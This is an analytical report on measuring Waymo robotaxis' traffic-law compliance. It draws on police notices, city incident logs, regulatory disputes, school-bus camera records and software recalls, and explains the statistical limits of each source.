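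A robotaxi's appearance can affect both how often officers notice its violations and how often they write up the ones they notice. The San Bruno officers were already thinking about Waymos when they saw one make an illegal turn. If officers noticed 1% of human drivers' red-light violations and wrote up half of those, but noticed 2% of robotaxis' and wrote up three-quarters, robotaxis would get three times as many citations per violation as human drivers.

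Officers could also be more lenient with robotaxis. They might not want to fill in a form that carries no fine, or phone the company instead, as San Bruno's police did. The direction of the bias may change as the cars become familiar, so an analyst can't apply the same correction every year.

Human drivers also behave differently when they can see a patrol car. The San Bruno Waymo made an illegal U-turn in front of one, which few people would knowingly do. Unless a robotaxi's software responds to police as people do, officers will see something closer to its normal driving. Human citation rates would then make people look more law-abiding than they are when no police are in sight, which is another reason to prefer measurements from automated cameras.

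Comparisons should also leave out offences that a robotaxi can't commit. Human drivers get citations for driving drunk, using a phone and driving without a licence, so a robotaxi fleet could have a lower overall citation rate than they do even if it ran more red lights.

### A more assertive driving style

Others besides the San Bruno officers also noticed a change in Waymo's driving in 2025. Bindley's article in The Wall Street Journal that December describes two Waymos changing lanes together in a tunnel and another pulling away as soon as a pedestrian had crossed in front of it. One Waymo moved off from a four-way stop alongside another car instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling.

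Waymo confirmed it had changed the software. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. One frequent passenger had avoided taking Waymos downtown because they got stuck behind other vehicles, but now thought they handled traffic as well as an Uber driver.

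Some of this behaviour is lawful, such as setting off promptly when the light turns green or taking a gap that a more timid driver would leave. In other cases, Waymo accepts that the car will break the letter of a rule. Ludwick gave the example of a delivery truck blocking a lane, where a driver should not cross a double yellow line but should not obstruct traffic either. Waymo's cars now cross the line to get around the truck, as many human drivers would.

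The evidence for other violations is weaker. Bindley reports a resident's second-hand account of a Waymo rolling slowly through a stop sign, but Waymo says its cars are designed to stop completely. A few anecdotes can't show whether the violation rate rose, especially after people began looking for aggressive driving.

Police in California had no way to issue moving citations to driverless cars in 2025, so those citations could not have shown the change in Waymo's driving style. The notices began only after Waymo had introduced the new style, so there is no earlier count to compare them with. Parking tickets rose over the same period, but more stops or stricter enforcement could have caused this, and choosing where to stop is a different task from deciding when to change lanes.

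Notices might help detect future changes in the violation rate if police issue enough of them. Suppose a software update increases the violation rate by 25% while enforcement and mileage stay the same. Police would need to issue about 144 notices before the update and 180 after it for the difference to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. With only ten notices beforehand, even a doubling to 20 would fall just short of that threshold.

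Even a large sample would miss violations that officers tolerate. If police rarely stop human drivers for crossing a double yellow line to pass a delivery truck, they are unlikely to write many notices when Waymos do it. Waymo could make that manoeuvre routine across its fleet with hardly any effect on the number of notices.

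## Complaints and city incident logs

If a robotaxi stalls outside a fire station for ten minutes without hitting anything, its operator files no crash report, and the car will probably be gone before a parking officer can ticket it. Such stops worry cities because they can delay fire engines, ambulances and buses. But cities have little power over robotaxis. In California, state agencies issue the permits, and Texas has barred its cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017. San Francisco and Austin therefore log incidents themselves, partly to have evidence to show the companies and the state.

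### How cities make the records

San Francisco's firefighters write a report when a driverless car gets in their way. The city summarised these reports in *San Francisco's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19144* (2023), a filing with state regulators. Cars had blocked fire stations, forced engines to back out or drive around the block, nearly hit crews and hoses, and driven unpredictably into emergency scenes. The city cited 18 written reports at the end of May 2023 and 55 by 7 August. The cars may have got in the way more often, but firefighters may also have become more willing to write reports once the city was using them.

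Muni, the city's bus and rail system, logs delays to its services. WIRED found that in October 2022 Muni told staff to use the standard term "driverless car" when they reported a near miss, collision or delay involving one. WIRED also warned that staff don't always follow such directives exactly. Muni supplied video for eight of the first 12 reports, so a researcher could check most of them, which is rarely possible with a resident's complaint.

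Muni's records also give times. According to SFMTA's *Post Incident Summaries* (2026), a disabled Waymo at Hyde and Pacific streets delayed a cable car line from 5:55 to 6:25 p.m. on 26 February 2026. For 2024, the city attributed a total of 2 hours 12 minutes of lost service to Waymo cars that blocked or hit transit vehicles, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Last Year Waymo's Autonomous Vehicles Got 589 Parking Tickets in San Francisco*. The cable car delay equals nearly a quarter of the 2024 total, so a few such breakdowns can change the annual figure a lot.

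Residents report problems by calling 911 or the city's non-emergency line, 311. Futurism, citing records obtained by Fast Company, reports that complaints about "unplanned stops" surged after June 2024. The SFMTA then gave dispatchers a separate category, "Driverless Car Incidents". This makes incidents easier to find, so better labelling may explain part of any later rise.

Austin publishes a single incident log. According to the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles*, transportation staff compile it from 311 requests and reports by other city departments, and update it on Mondays. They do not validate the reports, and they leave out incidents that people only posted about on social media. The local TV station KVUE reports that the dashboard has categories such as blocking traffic and ignoring police directions, and that the city passes complaints on to the companies and the state.

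The category assigned to an incident may not show what happened. In September 2023, driverless cars twice hindered Austin fire engines, and the city logged both events as "near misses", according to Axios' *Austin emergency officials grapple with autonomous vehicles* (2023). Someone searching the log for blocked emergency vehicles could overlook both events.

### The published counts

No city has published a consistent annual series. San Francisco's figures come from its filings and from news reports, including one by the local site 48 Hills. Austin's earliest count is in Axios' *Complaints mount as robotaxis roll through Austin streets* (2023). Later counts are in The Texas Tribune (2026), The Austin Chronicle and Dallas Observer (2026).

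| Record | Period | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco: unplanned stops in traffic lanes | May to December 2022 | 92, mainly Cruise | 48 Hills |
| San Francisco: street interference of all kinds | June 2022 to June 2023 | Almost 600 | City & County of San Francisco |
| San Francisco: fire department reports | To 7 August 2023 | 55 | City & County of San Francisco |
| Muni: delays, all companies | September 2022 to 8 March 2023 | 12 reports, at least 83 minutes | WIRED |
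| Muni: service lost to Waymo | 2024 | 2 hours 12 minutes | Slashdot |
| Austin: all reports | July to early September 2023 | 19, mostly Cruise | Axios |
| Austin: all reports | 2023 to early March 2026 | 230 | The Texas Tribune |
| Austin: all reports | 2023 to late April 2026 | 248 | The Austin Chronicle |
| Austin: all reports | January to about mid-May 2026 | 31 | Dallas Observer |

San Francisco's counts of 92 and 600 cover overlapping periods and use different definitions, so they do not show a sixfold rise. Austin's figures imply at least 217 reports before 2026, or about 87 a year, and a similar pace of about 83 a year in early 2026. Robotaxi traffic grew substantially over the same period.

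Axios' *Austin residents and first responders report issues with robotaxis* (2024) counted 19 reports about Waymo by December 2024, when its cars had driven about 0.6 million driverless miles in Austin. That is roughly 32 reports per million miles. According to Waymo, the total had reached 21.1 million miles by June 2026. Even if all the remaining reports in the April 2026 log concerned Waymo, and a quarter of the added miles came after the April count, the later rate would be only about 15 reports per million miles.

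The cars may have improved, but the log isn't enough to rule out two other explanations. Some of the early reports may concern human-supervised cars, whose miles Waymo's total excludes, and residents may have stopped calling once the cars became a familiar sight.

### The dispute before the Public Utilities Commission

A company that wants to charge passengers for driverless rides in California needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission. In December 2022 Waymo asked to run a paid service throughout San Francisco, at all hours and with no limit on the number of cars. Cruise sought a similar expansion. The city protested in January 2023 because it wanted the Commission to collect more data and to approve growth in steps that depended on how well the cars performed.

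The city's evidence was its log of almost 600 incidents, which increased sharply from March 2023. People had reported unexpected stops, as well as cars entering construction zones where city employees were working, passing caution tape around downed power lines, and failing to obey traffic officers promptly. The city also warned that blocking a single Muni train for 15 minutes could disrupt service for hours. Some of the city's figures described potential harm. According to 48 Hills, the January letter cited three cases in which stalled robotaxis blocked four Muni lines, and estimated that they would have delayed about 11,700 riders at peak times, although none of them happened at a peak time.

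San Francisco admitted that its analysis depended on "happenstance reports" from residents and city workers. Companies had no duty even to track street interference, so the city wanted the Commission to make them report it and to set standards for it. Information on how long stops lasted was particularly lacking. City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), a presentation to the Commission, shows a redacted answer from Cruise about its response times, while the city's own records had stops lasting from minutes to hours.

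When the companies reported to the Commission on 7 August 2023, Waymo counted 58 "vehicle retrieval events", which had taken an average of ten minutes to resolve. This figure isn't comparable with the city's 600 incidents, because it includes only Waymo cars that staff had to go out and fetch, under a definition the companies had written themselves. The city's total covers several companies and many kinds of trouble. Waymo had also not explained when it started timing each event. Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson said that a fire can double in size in a minute, and that some cars had interfered with her crews for 30 minutes.

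Neither side produced the number of emergency scenes that robotaxis had passed without causing trouble, so nobody could calculate how often they failed.

Three days later the Commission approved both companies' requests. In its resolutions, it treated the city's anecdotes as too weak to change its findings. Commissioner Shiroma disagreed and wanted to delay the vote until the companies had better explained why the incidents occurred. Commissioners who supported approval said the companies had met the existing requirements, which dated from 2020 and set no threshold for operational performance. The Commission accepted that stalled cars and poor interactions with first responders were a concern. Commissioner Houck asked staff to report in three months with options for limiting fleets if the problem grew.

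The Commission was right that the logs could not give a reliable failure rate. But the companies held much of the data needed to calculate one, and the Commission could have made them report it before approving unlimited growth. San Francisco made this argument in September, when it asked the Commission to reconsider.

Within days of the vote, Cruise's cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire engine. According to the California State Assembly paper, the DMV then arranged a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet. In 2024 the legislature responded to San Francisco's complaints with Assembly Bill 1777. Besides creating the notice of noncompliance, the law requires companies to keep a dedicated emergency phone line and lets officials tell them, by "geofencing" message, to keep cars out of an area. The DMV's 2026 rules also require companies to report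 immobilised cars, which meets part of the city's request from three years earlier.

### The Austin shooting

Early on 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people on West Sixth Street in Austin. A widely shared video shows a Waymo blocking an ambulance on its way to the scene. An officer got into the car and drove it into a garage within about two minutes, and the ambulance took another route. Emergency officials told The Texas Tribune that the delay had no significant effect on patient care.

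A less publicised encounter minutes later may be more informative about compliance. At a council meeting on 29 April, fire officials described four or five Waymos queued at Sixth and Guadalupe with ambulances backing up behind them. Firefighters and police tried to wave the cars on for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light. The cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote staff. The officers' directions overrode the light, so the cars were probably breaking the law by not following those directions, even when they obeyed the light.

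Police lieutenant William White told the meeting that officers had noticed the problem since July 2023, and that the cars were "complying more with traffic signals than they are with the officers". The log contains earlier examples. On 19 October 2024, during a Formula 1 weekend and a major college football game, a Waymo ignored police directions and drove past security near the stadium. Another partly blocked an intersection and held up a bus under escort.

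Waymo did not attend the April meeting. It told The Austin Chronicle that it had already answered officials' questions and given them a confidential account of the event, including planned improvements to its emergency procedures. The public can't see Waymo's data, which is the only data that could show what the cars at Sixth and Guadalupe detected and why they stayed put.

### NHTSA's warning in July 2026

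In a letter to driverless car developers on 8 July, the federal regulator NHTSA (2026) said it had identified "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders over the previous several months. It said cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

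The letter contains no count, dates, places or company names. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions cases that were already public, such as a Waymo in Dallas that partly blocked fire trucks' route in late May. NHTSA may have had much more evidence, but readers of the letter can't tell whether "multiple instances" means ten or several hundred, or whether the failure rate per emergency scene had risen.

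NHTSA could ask for a fix without knowing the precise failure rate, because blocking even one ambulance can lead to a death, but it would need that rate to judge whether the fix had worked.

NHTSA told developers it would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) reports that a week after the letter, NHTSA had not opened an investigation into the issue, and it was unclear what penalty a company might face. Waymo declined to comment to Axios. When first responders made similar complaints in the spring, Waymo said it valued their feedback and had trained more than 35,000 of them, according to AI Directory. That training helps crews move a stalled car but does not prevent cars from driving into emergency scenes.

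NHTSA was easing other rules at the same time. Its press release *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* lists streamlined exemptions for driverless vehicles and new work on performance standards.

### How much do the logs miss?

When a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stalled across the city. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports more than 1,500 stalled cars. That is more than Waymo's reported fleet for the whole Bay Area at the time, so it probably counts some cars more than once. Staff or first responders had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

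City staff searched 311 and 911 calls, fire department reports and transit reports from that day. They counted several calls about one event as a single incident and dropped general complaints that gave no location. According to SFMTA, this left 42 incidents, or about one for every 36 stalls. If each incident involved five cars on average, the records would cover only 14% of the stalls. People may report a larger share on an ordinary day, when one stopped car stands out.

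Austin's log seems to miss most collisions too. The city recorded two involving a self-driving car in 2024, while The Texas Tribune found nearly two dozen in the federal crash reports. The Tribune also compared the city's two with 15,872 crashes of all kinds in Travis County to show that robotaxi collisions are rare, but the difference is mostly due to how few robotaxis there were.

### Who complains, and about what

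Complaint counts also depend on a few people. Of Austin's first 19 complaints, eight came from residents, seven from firefighters and four from police. The crew of one fire engine was involved in five of the seven fire reports. Its station may have been on a street where Cruise's cars caused constant trouble, or the crew may have been more diligent about reporting than others. If the crew had moved to another station, the count might have fallen without any change in the driving.

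Half of the eight residents objected to noise, cameras or the number of cars on their street, without describing a particular manoeuvre. These complaints are reasonable, but driving down a public street twenty times a night is legal. An analyst looking for violations has to read each entry and decide which rule, if any, the car might have broken. This is often impossible when the entry is a short, unverified account by someone who saw the car for a few seconds.

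Publicity could increase complaints after an event like the Austin shooting, because people learn where to complain and start watching for mistakes. Analysts could check for this by comparing public reports with Muni's delay records, since bus drivers have to explain delays whether or not robotaxis are in the news.

The most serious limitation is the lack of comparable data on human drivers. They also block ambulances and stop on tram tracks, but Austin has no dashboard for them. A resident may drive around a double-parked delivery van without reporting it but report a Waymo that does the same, because the city has asked for reports about Waymos.

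Muni's logs list delays from every cause, including collisions between other vehicles, fires and medical emergencies, so researchers could use them to compare robotaxis with human-driven cars. They could add up the minutes lost when each kind of car blocked the same lines, then divide each total by that group's miles on those streets. They would need the full logs, since the published summaries may leave out short delays, and would have to check that staff describe both kinds of car with equal care. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

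### Failures that no form anticipated

Incident logs are much better at showing that a problem exists than at measuring it. Firefighters can describe whatever happened in a log, while a crash form only has boxes for the failures its designers thought of. In October 2025 a Waymo entered a fire scene in Austin, backed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with pressurised water. This put a fire crew at risk, but it would not have counted as a crash under the federal rules unless someone claimed damage or injury.

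Complaints can also arrive years before official data. Austin police described trouble with hand signals in the summer of 2023, three years before NHTSA's letter. Before its 2026 rules, California's DMV learned of immobilised cars only from social media and the news, according to the Assembly paper.

Callers' reports sometimes add to a company's own account. On the night of the San Francisco power cut, reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., according to a city filing held by the CPUC. Waymo says it had already suspended service by then, but its cars were still in the road.

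## Investigations and recalls over a single broken rule

In two Waymo cases, a single broken rule can be followed from discovery to repair. City complaint logs rarely make this possible because they cover so many kinds of behaviour. In Austin and Atlanta, Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, and on freeways in Arizona and California they entered lanes closed for construction. In both cases Waymo changed its software, but more violations followed.

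### School buses in Austin

Texas drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus displaying its stop signals. By mid-January 2026, the Austin school district had recorded 24 violations of this rule by Waymo cars since the school year began in August, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

The count comes from cameras that the district fitted to all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News. The cameras record vehicles that pass while the bus's stop arm is out. Under a city ordinance, tickets are mailed to the car's registered owner, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, so a car can be ticketed even if it has no driver.

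Cameras on Austin's school buses had been filming Waymo's violations for weeks before the school district recognised the problem, and its bus drivers had reported nothing. In September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while children were getting off, and video of it prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. The Austin district reviewed its own footage only after hearing about Atlanta, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. NHTSA had expected more cases to turn up because Waymo was driving about two million miles a week.

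According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said that the Atlanta bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, that the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children. This could explain the Atlanta incident, but not the repeated incidents in another city.

The dates of the Austin violations come from the district's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), and from two news reports, CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* and Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

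| Date | Violations | State of Waymo's software |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August to about 5 November 2025 | 14 | Before the fix |
| After Waymo's letter of 5 November, to 14 November | 5 | Waymo was installing the fix in stages |
| 1 December | 1 | All affected cars had the fix from 17 November |
| 11, 13 and 19 December | 3 | Same; Waymo had filed the recall on 10 December |
| 12 January 2026 | 1 | Same |

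The list may not be exact. It includes 13 December, a Saturday, when school buses are unlikely to run, and the total of 24 may leave out another incident that federal investigators mention, on 14 January.

School bus camera records are much better evidence than parking tickets or complaints. The rule hardly varies from one street to the next, and video can show whether the stop arm was out. Every bus has cameras, and they film human drivers too, so robotaxis aren't watched more closely than other cars. Because Waymo gave a date for its fix, anyone can count the violations before and after it. The main missing figure is the number of times a Waymo met a stopped bus and waited properly.

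### A rule about buses that overrode another

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. Its software already had features to keep the cars from blocking "priority vehicles", including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had recognised a school bus and was waiting for it sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way, and drove on to clear the road. It wrongly put keeping out of the bus's way ahead of staying stopped.

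Waymo's monitoring detected the earliest known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed the bus. Nobody ticketed the car. In October, engineers looking into a rising rate of such events found the cause. Waymo could therefore calculate how often its cars passed stopped buses, but the recall report gives no rate.

This fault cannot explain all of the Austin violations. The district's cameras recorded Waymos passing buses from the first week of school in August, before most cars had the new software. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. By then, Austin alone had recorded 19 violations. Either at least seven of those had another cause, or Waymo had not linked them to the fault.

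The incident of 12 January 2026 happened differently. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The software had stopped the car correctly, but a person gave the wrong answer. The violation still counts against Waymo's service, but correcting the software's priorities would not have prevented it.

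### Did the fix work?

The district told Waymo on 20 November that the updates were "clearly not working as intended", because Waymo's cars had committed five violations since the company's reassuring letter of 5 November. But Waymo did not finish installing the fix until 17 November, so some of those cars may still have had the old software, and a fair test of the fix would count only violations from 18 November onward.

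Before then, the district counted about 1.5 violations a week. Eight weeks passed between 18 November and 14 January, and holidays probably closed the schools for about three of them. At the old rate, five school weeks would produce 7.5 violations, and the cameras recorded five or six. If the rate had not improved, there would still be about a 38% chance of six or fewer violations. Five or six would also be unsurprising if the rate had halved, so the Austin figures show that violations continued but give little evidence about whether they became less frequent.

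The federal investigators had more cases to examine. Education Week (2026) reports that the NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January because of the Austin incidents. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its original investigation with a recall query, which examines whether a recall fixed the defect. The query covers 2,895 cars. NHTSA states in *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses* that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025.

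The period after the fix was much longer than the one before it, so the weekly rate of violations could have fallen even though most of them came after the fix. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Waymo's cars passed 20 buses in the 13 school weeks before the fix and 25 in the 35 or so school weeks since. Most of the violations would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have more than halved. The real numbers are not public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the agency's summary marks the total as confidential and lists only eight citations from Austin.

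A recall is supposed to remove a defect, so a lower rate would not settle NHTSA's question. The agency needs to know whether the cars that passed buses after the recall did so for the original reason or for new ones, such as a remote assistant's mistake.

Waymo has maintained that the update helped. In January it told The Independent, in *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*, that it had seen "material improvement" and wanted its cars to do better than human drivers around school buses. The previous month it had collected data on the district's buses and their light patterns. By November it said its cars had received no citations since March.

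About 20 school weeks without a ticket would be strong evidence if the cameras were still running and tickets were still being issued. At the autumn 2025 rate, there would have been about 30 tickets in Austin alone over that period. Their absence would suggest that the November 2025 update was not enough but that later changes largely worked. However, a car can pass a bus without getting a citation, as happened on 22 September 2025. The district could check Waymo's statement by publishing its own count for the rest of 2026.

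### What the same cameras recorded of human drivers

Human drivers often pass stopped school buses. School Bus Fleet, citing the local station KXAN, reports that Austin's cameras recorded thousands of violations during the school year, and officials said the vast majority involved human drivers. In the 12 January incident, people were driving five of the six vehicles that passed the bus.

To compare Waymo with human drivers using these totals, a researcher would need to know what share of the traffic around school buses is Waymo's. If the cameras had recorded 3,000 violations over the same months, Waymo's 24 would be 0.8% of them, and its cars would have done worse than human drivers only if they made up less than 0.8% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Nobody appears to have published that share. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before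 it decided on the recall, but the recall report does not give those rates.

The district's police instead compared the Waymos with people who had been ticketed. Assistant chief Travis Pickford told The Texas Tribune that "the Waymos were not learning." He told Fox 7 Austin that about 98% of people who got a ticket in the first semester did not get a second.

The 98% figure doesn't show that human drivers learned from their tickets. Suppose the cameras caught 5,000 of 500,000 drivers in a semester. A driver picked at random would have a 99% chance of getting no ticket, so drivers with a 98% chance of avoiding a second one would be doing slightly worse than average. People ticketed late in the semester also had little time to offend again. The comparison also treats Waymo's whole Austin fleet as one driver.

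Pickford's argument had some merit, though, because a ticket gives a human driver a reason to be careful next time, while a Waymo drives the same way until the company changes its software or procedures. The district therefore asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee compliance. Waymo refused. A pause would have reduced violations immediately, whatever their cause, but it would also have suspended service for about eight hours a day.

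### Closed lanes on freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes what went wrong the following spring. Information about the events of the autumn comes from press accounts of a later recall and of the California DMV's order.

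| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car passes ramp closure signs in Phoenix and enters a construction zone |
| 19 April | Five cars do the same |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates 3,871 cars, and resumes freeway driving from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more entries into closed lanes |
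| 6 November | Waymo issues another update; a car tries to pass a highway patrol traffic break |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes marked off with cones |
| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars |

According to the June recall, the cars sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. As with the school buses, part of the fault was in how the software ranked its goals. The Washington Times (2026) quoted a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, who said the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged.

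The June update was meant to help the cars recognise work zones, give those zones higher priority and slow down inside them. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and give remote staff more ability to help. But the entries resumed by October. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that the company updated its software again on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", and that three more cars drove into coned-off lanes three days later.

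The autumn total of 11 entries presumably includes the three cars on US Route 101 on 5 November. It is nearly as high as the 13 that led to the June recall, but Waymo has not published how many freeway closures its cars encountered in either period. The June update may have reduced the rate of entries, but it clearly did not stop them.

The 6 November encounter on Interstate 280 involved a different rule. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that during a traffic break, patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes, often so that crews can clear debris ahead. The Waymo tried to get past until the police blocked it. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the car briefly used the shoulder. Hogan did not know what a traffic break was when he first encountered one in California, but he slowed down because an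 officer was swerving in front of him.

### The ban and the November recalls

The DMV's order covers Waymo's permits for both passenger service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones despite earlier corrective action, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The order was narrower than the 2023 suspension of Cruise's driverless permits because Waymo could still drive on city streets.

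When the order became public on 17 November, Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the five areas where it had offered them. It kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. According to Potter, the DMV wants proof before lifting the ban that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no timetable.

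Eleven entries in about six weeks, three of them after an update meant to prevent them, are hard to describe as "largely isolated incidents", as Waymo did. None of the 11 led to a collision, but that does not resolve the DMV's concern for people working on foot in lanes they believed to be closed.

The two recalls of 19 November were at different stages:

- The recall over closed freeway lanes had no finished fix. Waymo was still working on one, and at the end of November its only protection was to keep the cars off freeways.
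- The recall over manual traffic control, meaning police or other officials directing vehicles by hand at an intersection, already had one. Waymo had finished installing it on 6 November.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall over hand signals came after a collision. A Waymo had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The fix should help cars that recognize an officer's signal and then lose sight of the officer. It is less clear whether it would help the cars that did not respond to firefighters and police waving them on after the Austin shooting in March. Neither recall clearly covers the traffic break on Interstate 280, which involved moving patrol cars on an open freeway.

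### Which records revealed the faults

Crash reports could not have revealed the school-bus fault, because it caused no collisions. Video from Atlanta made the problem public, and Austin's cameras showed it was a pattern. By contrast, NHTSA's investigation of the Waymo that hit a child in Santa Monica began with a crash report, according to *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

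Waymo seems to have recognised the construction-zone problem first. Its safety committee met on 20 April, the day after five cars had entered closures in Phoenix. According to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, the company told TechCrunch that it had voluntarily restricted freeway driving and notified state and federal regulators. The public got dates and numbers for the April entries only from the recall report in June. The entries in Waymo's autumn recall involved no collisions, so an analyst relying on crash reports would have missed them.

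A bystander's video made the traffic break public. Maxwell reported on 11 November that the highway patrol had not commented. Its officers could have written a notice of noncompliance, but there is no public sign that they did.

Only the hand-signal recall was prompted by a collision. Even in that case, crash reports would have been a slow way to find the problem, because Austin's police had noticed it in 2023.

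Waymo has the most complete record of such violations, but outsiders normally learn what is in it only when Waymo files a report. The public count of school-bus violations in Austin exists only because the school district had installed cameras to monitor human drivers.

### What it means to recall software

A carmaker that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA and remedy it. The owner of an ordinary car usually gets a letter and takes the car to a dealer. Waymo owns its cars and can update their software itself, so it sends no letters, and a recalled robotaxi may carry passengers the same day.

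A company can repair a fault well before it files a recall. Waymo had fixed the school-bus fault in all its affected cars by 17 November 2025, but decided on a recall on 2 December and filed it on 10 December. On 24 November, an NHTSA official was still asking the company whether it had a suitable software fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). An analyst who compares violations before and after the filing date would count more than three weeks of driving with the new software as driving before the fix.

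A recall can also come before the repair. When Waymo recalled its cars over driving on flooded roads, NHTSA recorded that a remedy was still being developed and that Waymo had meanwhile tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. The agency required an amended report describing the eventual fix. Keeping the cars off freeways served the same purpose in November. Such limits reduce violations by making the cars meet the situation less often, but the cars may be no better at handling it if they do.

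The number of cars recalled doesn't measure how often they broke the rule. Waymo recalled 4,488 cars over 11 entries into closed lanes because every car had the software that could make the mistake. In the school-bus report, Waymo estimated that all 3,067 recalled cars had the defect, although most had probably never passed a stopped bus illegally.

The number of recalls is a poor measure of compliance too. The June recall was Waymo's sixth, by TNW's count. The company calls its recalls voluntary, and it has some choice over when to treat bad driving as a safety defect. A rival that fixed similar faults without filing anything would have fewer recalls.

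### One mistake, many cars

Waymo's cars share their software, so if one misreads a set of cones, the others are likely to misread it too, whereas a second human driver may well read it correctly. Seven of the company's cars drove between the cones in a single day in May.

Suppose ten cars approach each of 1,000 lane closures. If every car has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of entering, there will be about ten entries, nearly all at different sites. If instead all ten cars misread one closure and enter it, and no car enters any of the others, there will also be ten entries. The violation rate is 0.1% in both cases, but in the second, one road crew faces ten cars in a row.

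Repeated errors also make a count less informative than it looks. The 13 entries behind the June recall happened on three days, with one, five and seven entries. If all 13 were independent, the usual estimate of chance variation in the count would be √13, or about 3.6. If the entries on each day had a common cause, the three days are the independent events, and the estimate becomes:

√(1² + 5² + 7²) = √75 ≈ 8.7

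The uncertainty is then about two-thirds of the count, as it would be with only two or three independent events. Some of the five Phoenix entries may have happened at different closures, which would make the true uncertainty somewhat lower. Ordinary confidence intervals would still be too narrow, because they assume independence. A few months without incidents after an update are therefore weak evidence that it worked, because the cars may not have met another closure of the kind they mishandle.

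Shared software also helps, because repetition makes a fault easier to notice and Waymo can correct every car within days of finding the cause, which no city could do with its human drivers. But a faulty update can spread quickly too. The software that made Waymos drive on past school buses reached most of the fleet within about a month of its release, which supports Koopman's proposal to restart the count after major updates. Waymo gives version dates in its recall reports but does not publish mileage by version.

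## Measuring compliance directly

Tickets, complaints and recalls all begin with a violation that somebody noticed. To measure a violation rate directly, an observer has to find every occasion on which a rule applied and count how often cars broke it. The observer then doesn't have to guess how many violations went unnoticed or unrecorded. Austin's school-bus cameras came close to allowing this, but the district published only the violations, not the number of Waymos that stopped for a school bus.

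A large fleet drives enough to measure even rare breaches quickly. If an observer sees no breaches on n independent occasions, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. It would take about 30,000 red lights with no breaches to show that a fleet runs fewer than one in 10,000. If its cars meet a red light every two miles, that is 60,000 miles, which Waymo drives in California in about four hours. The sample would need to cover many intersections over a longer period, because cars with the same software tend to repeat the same mistake.

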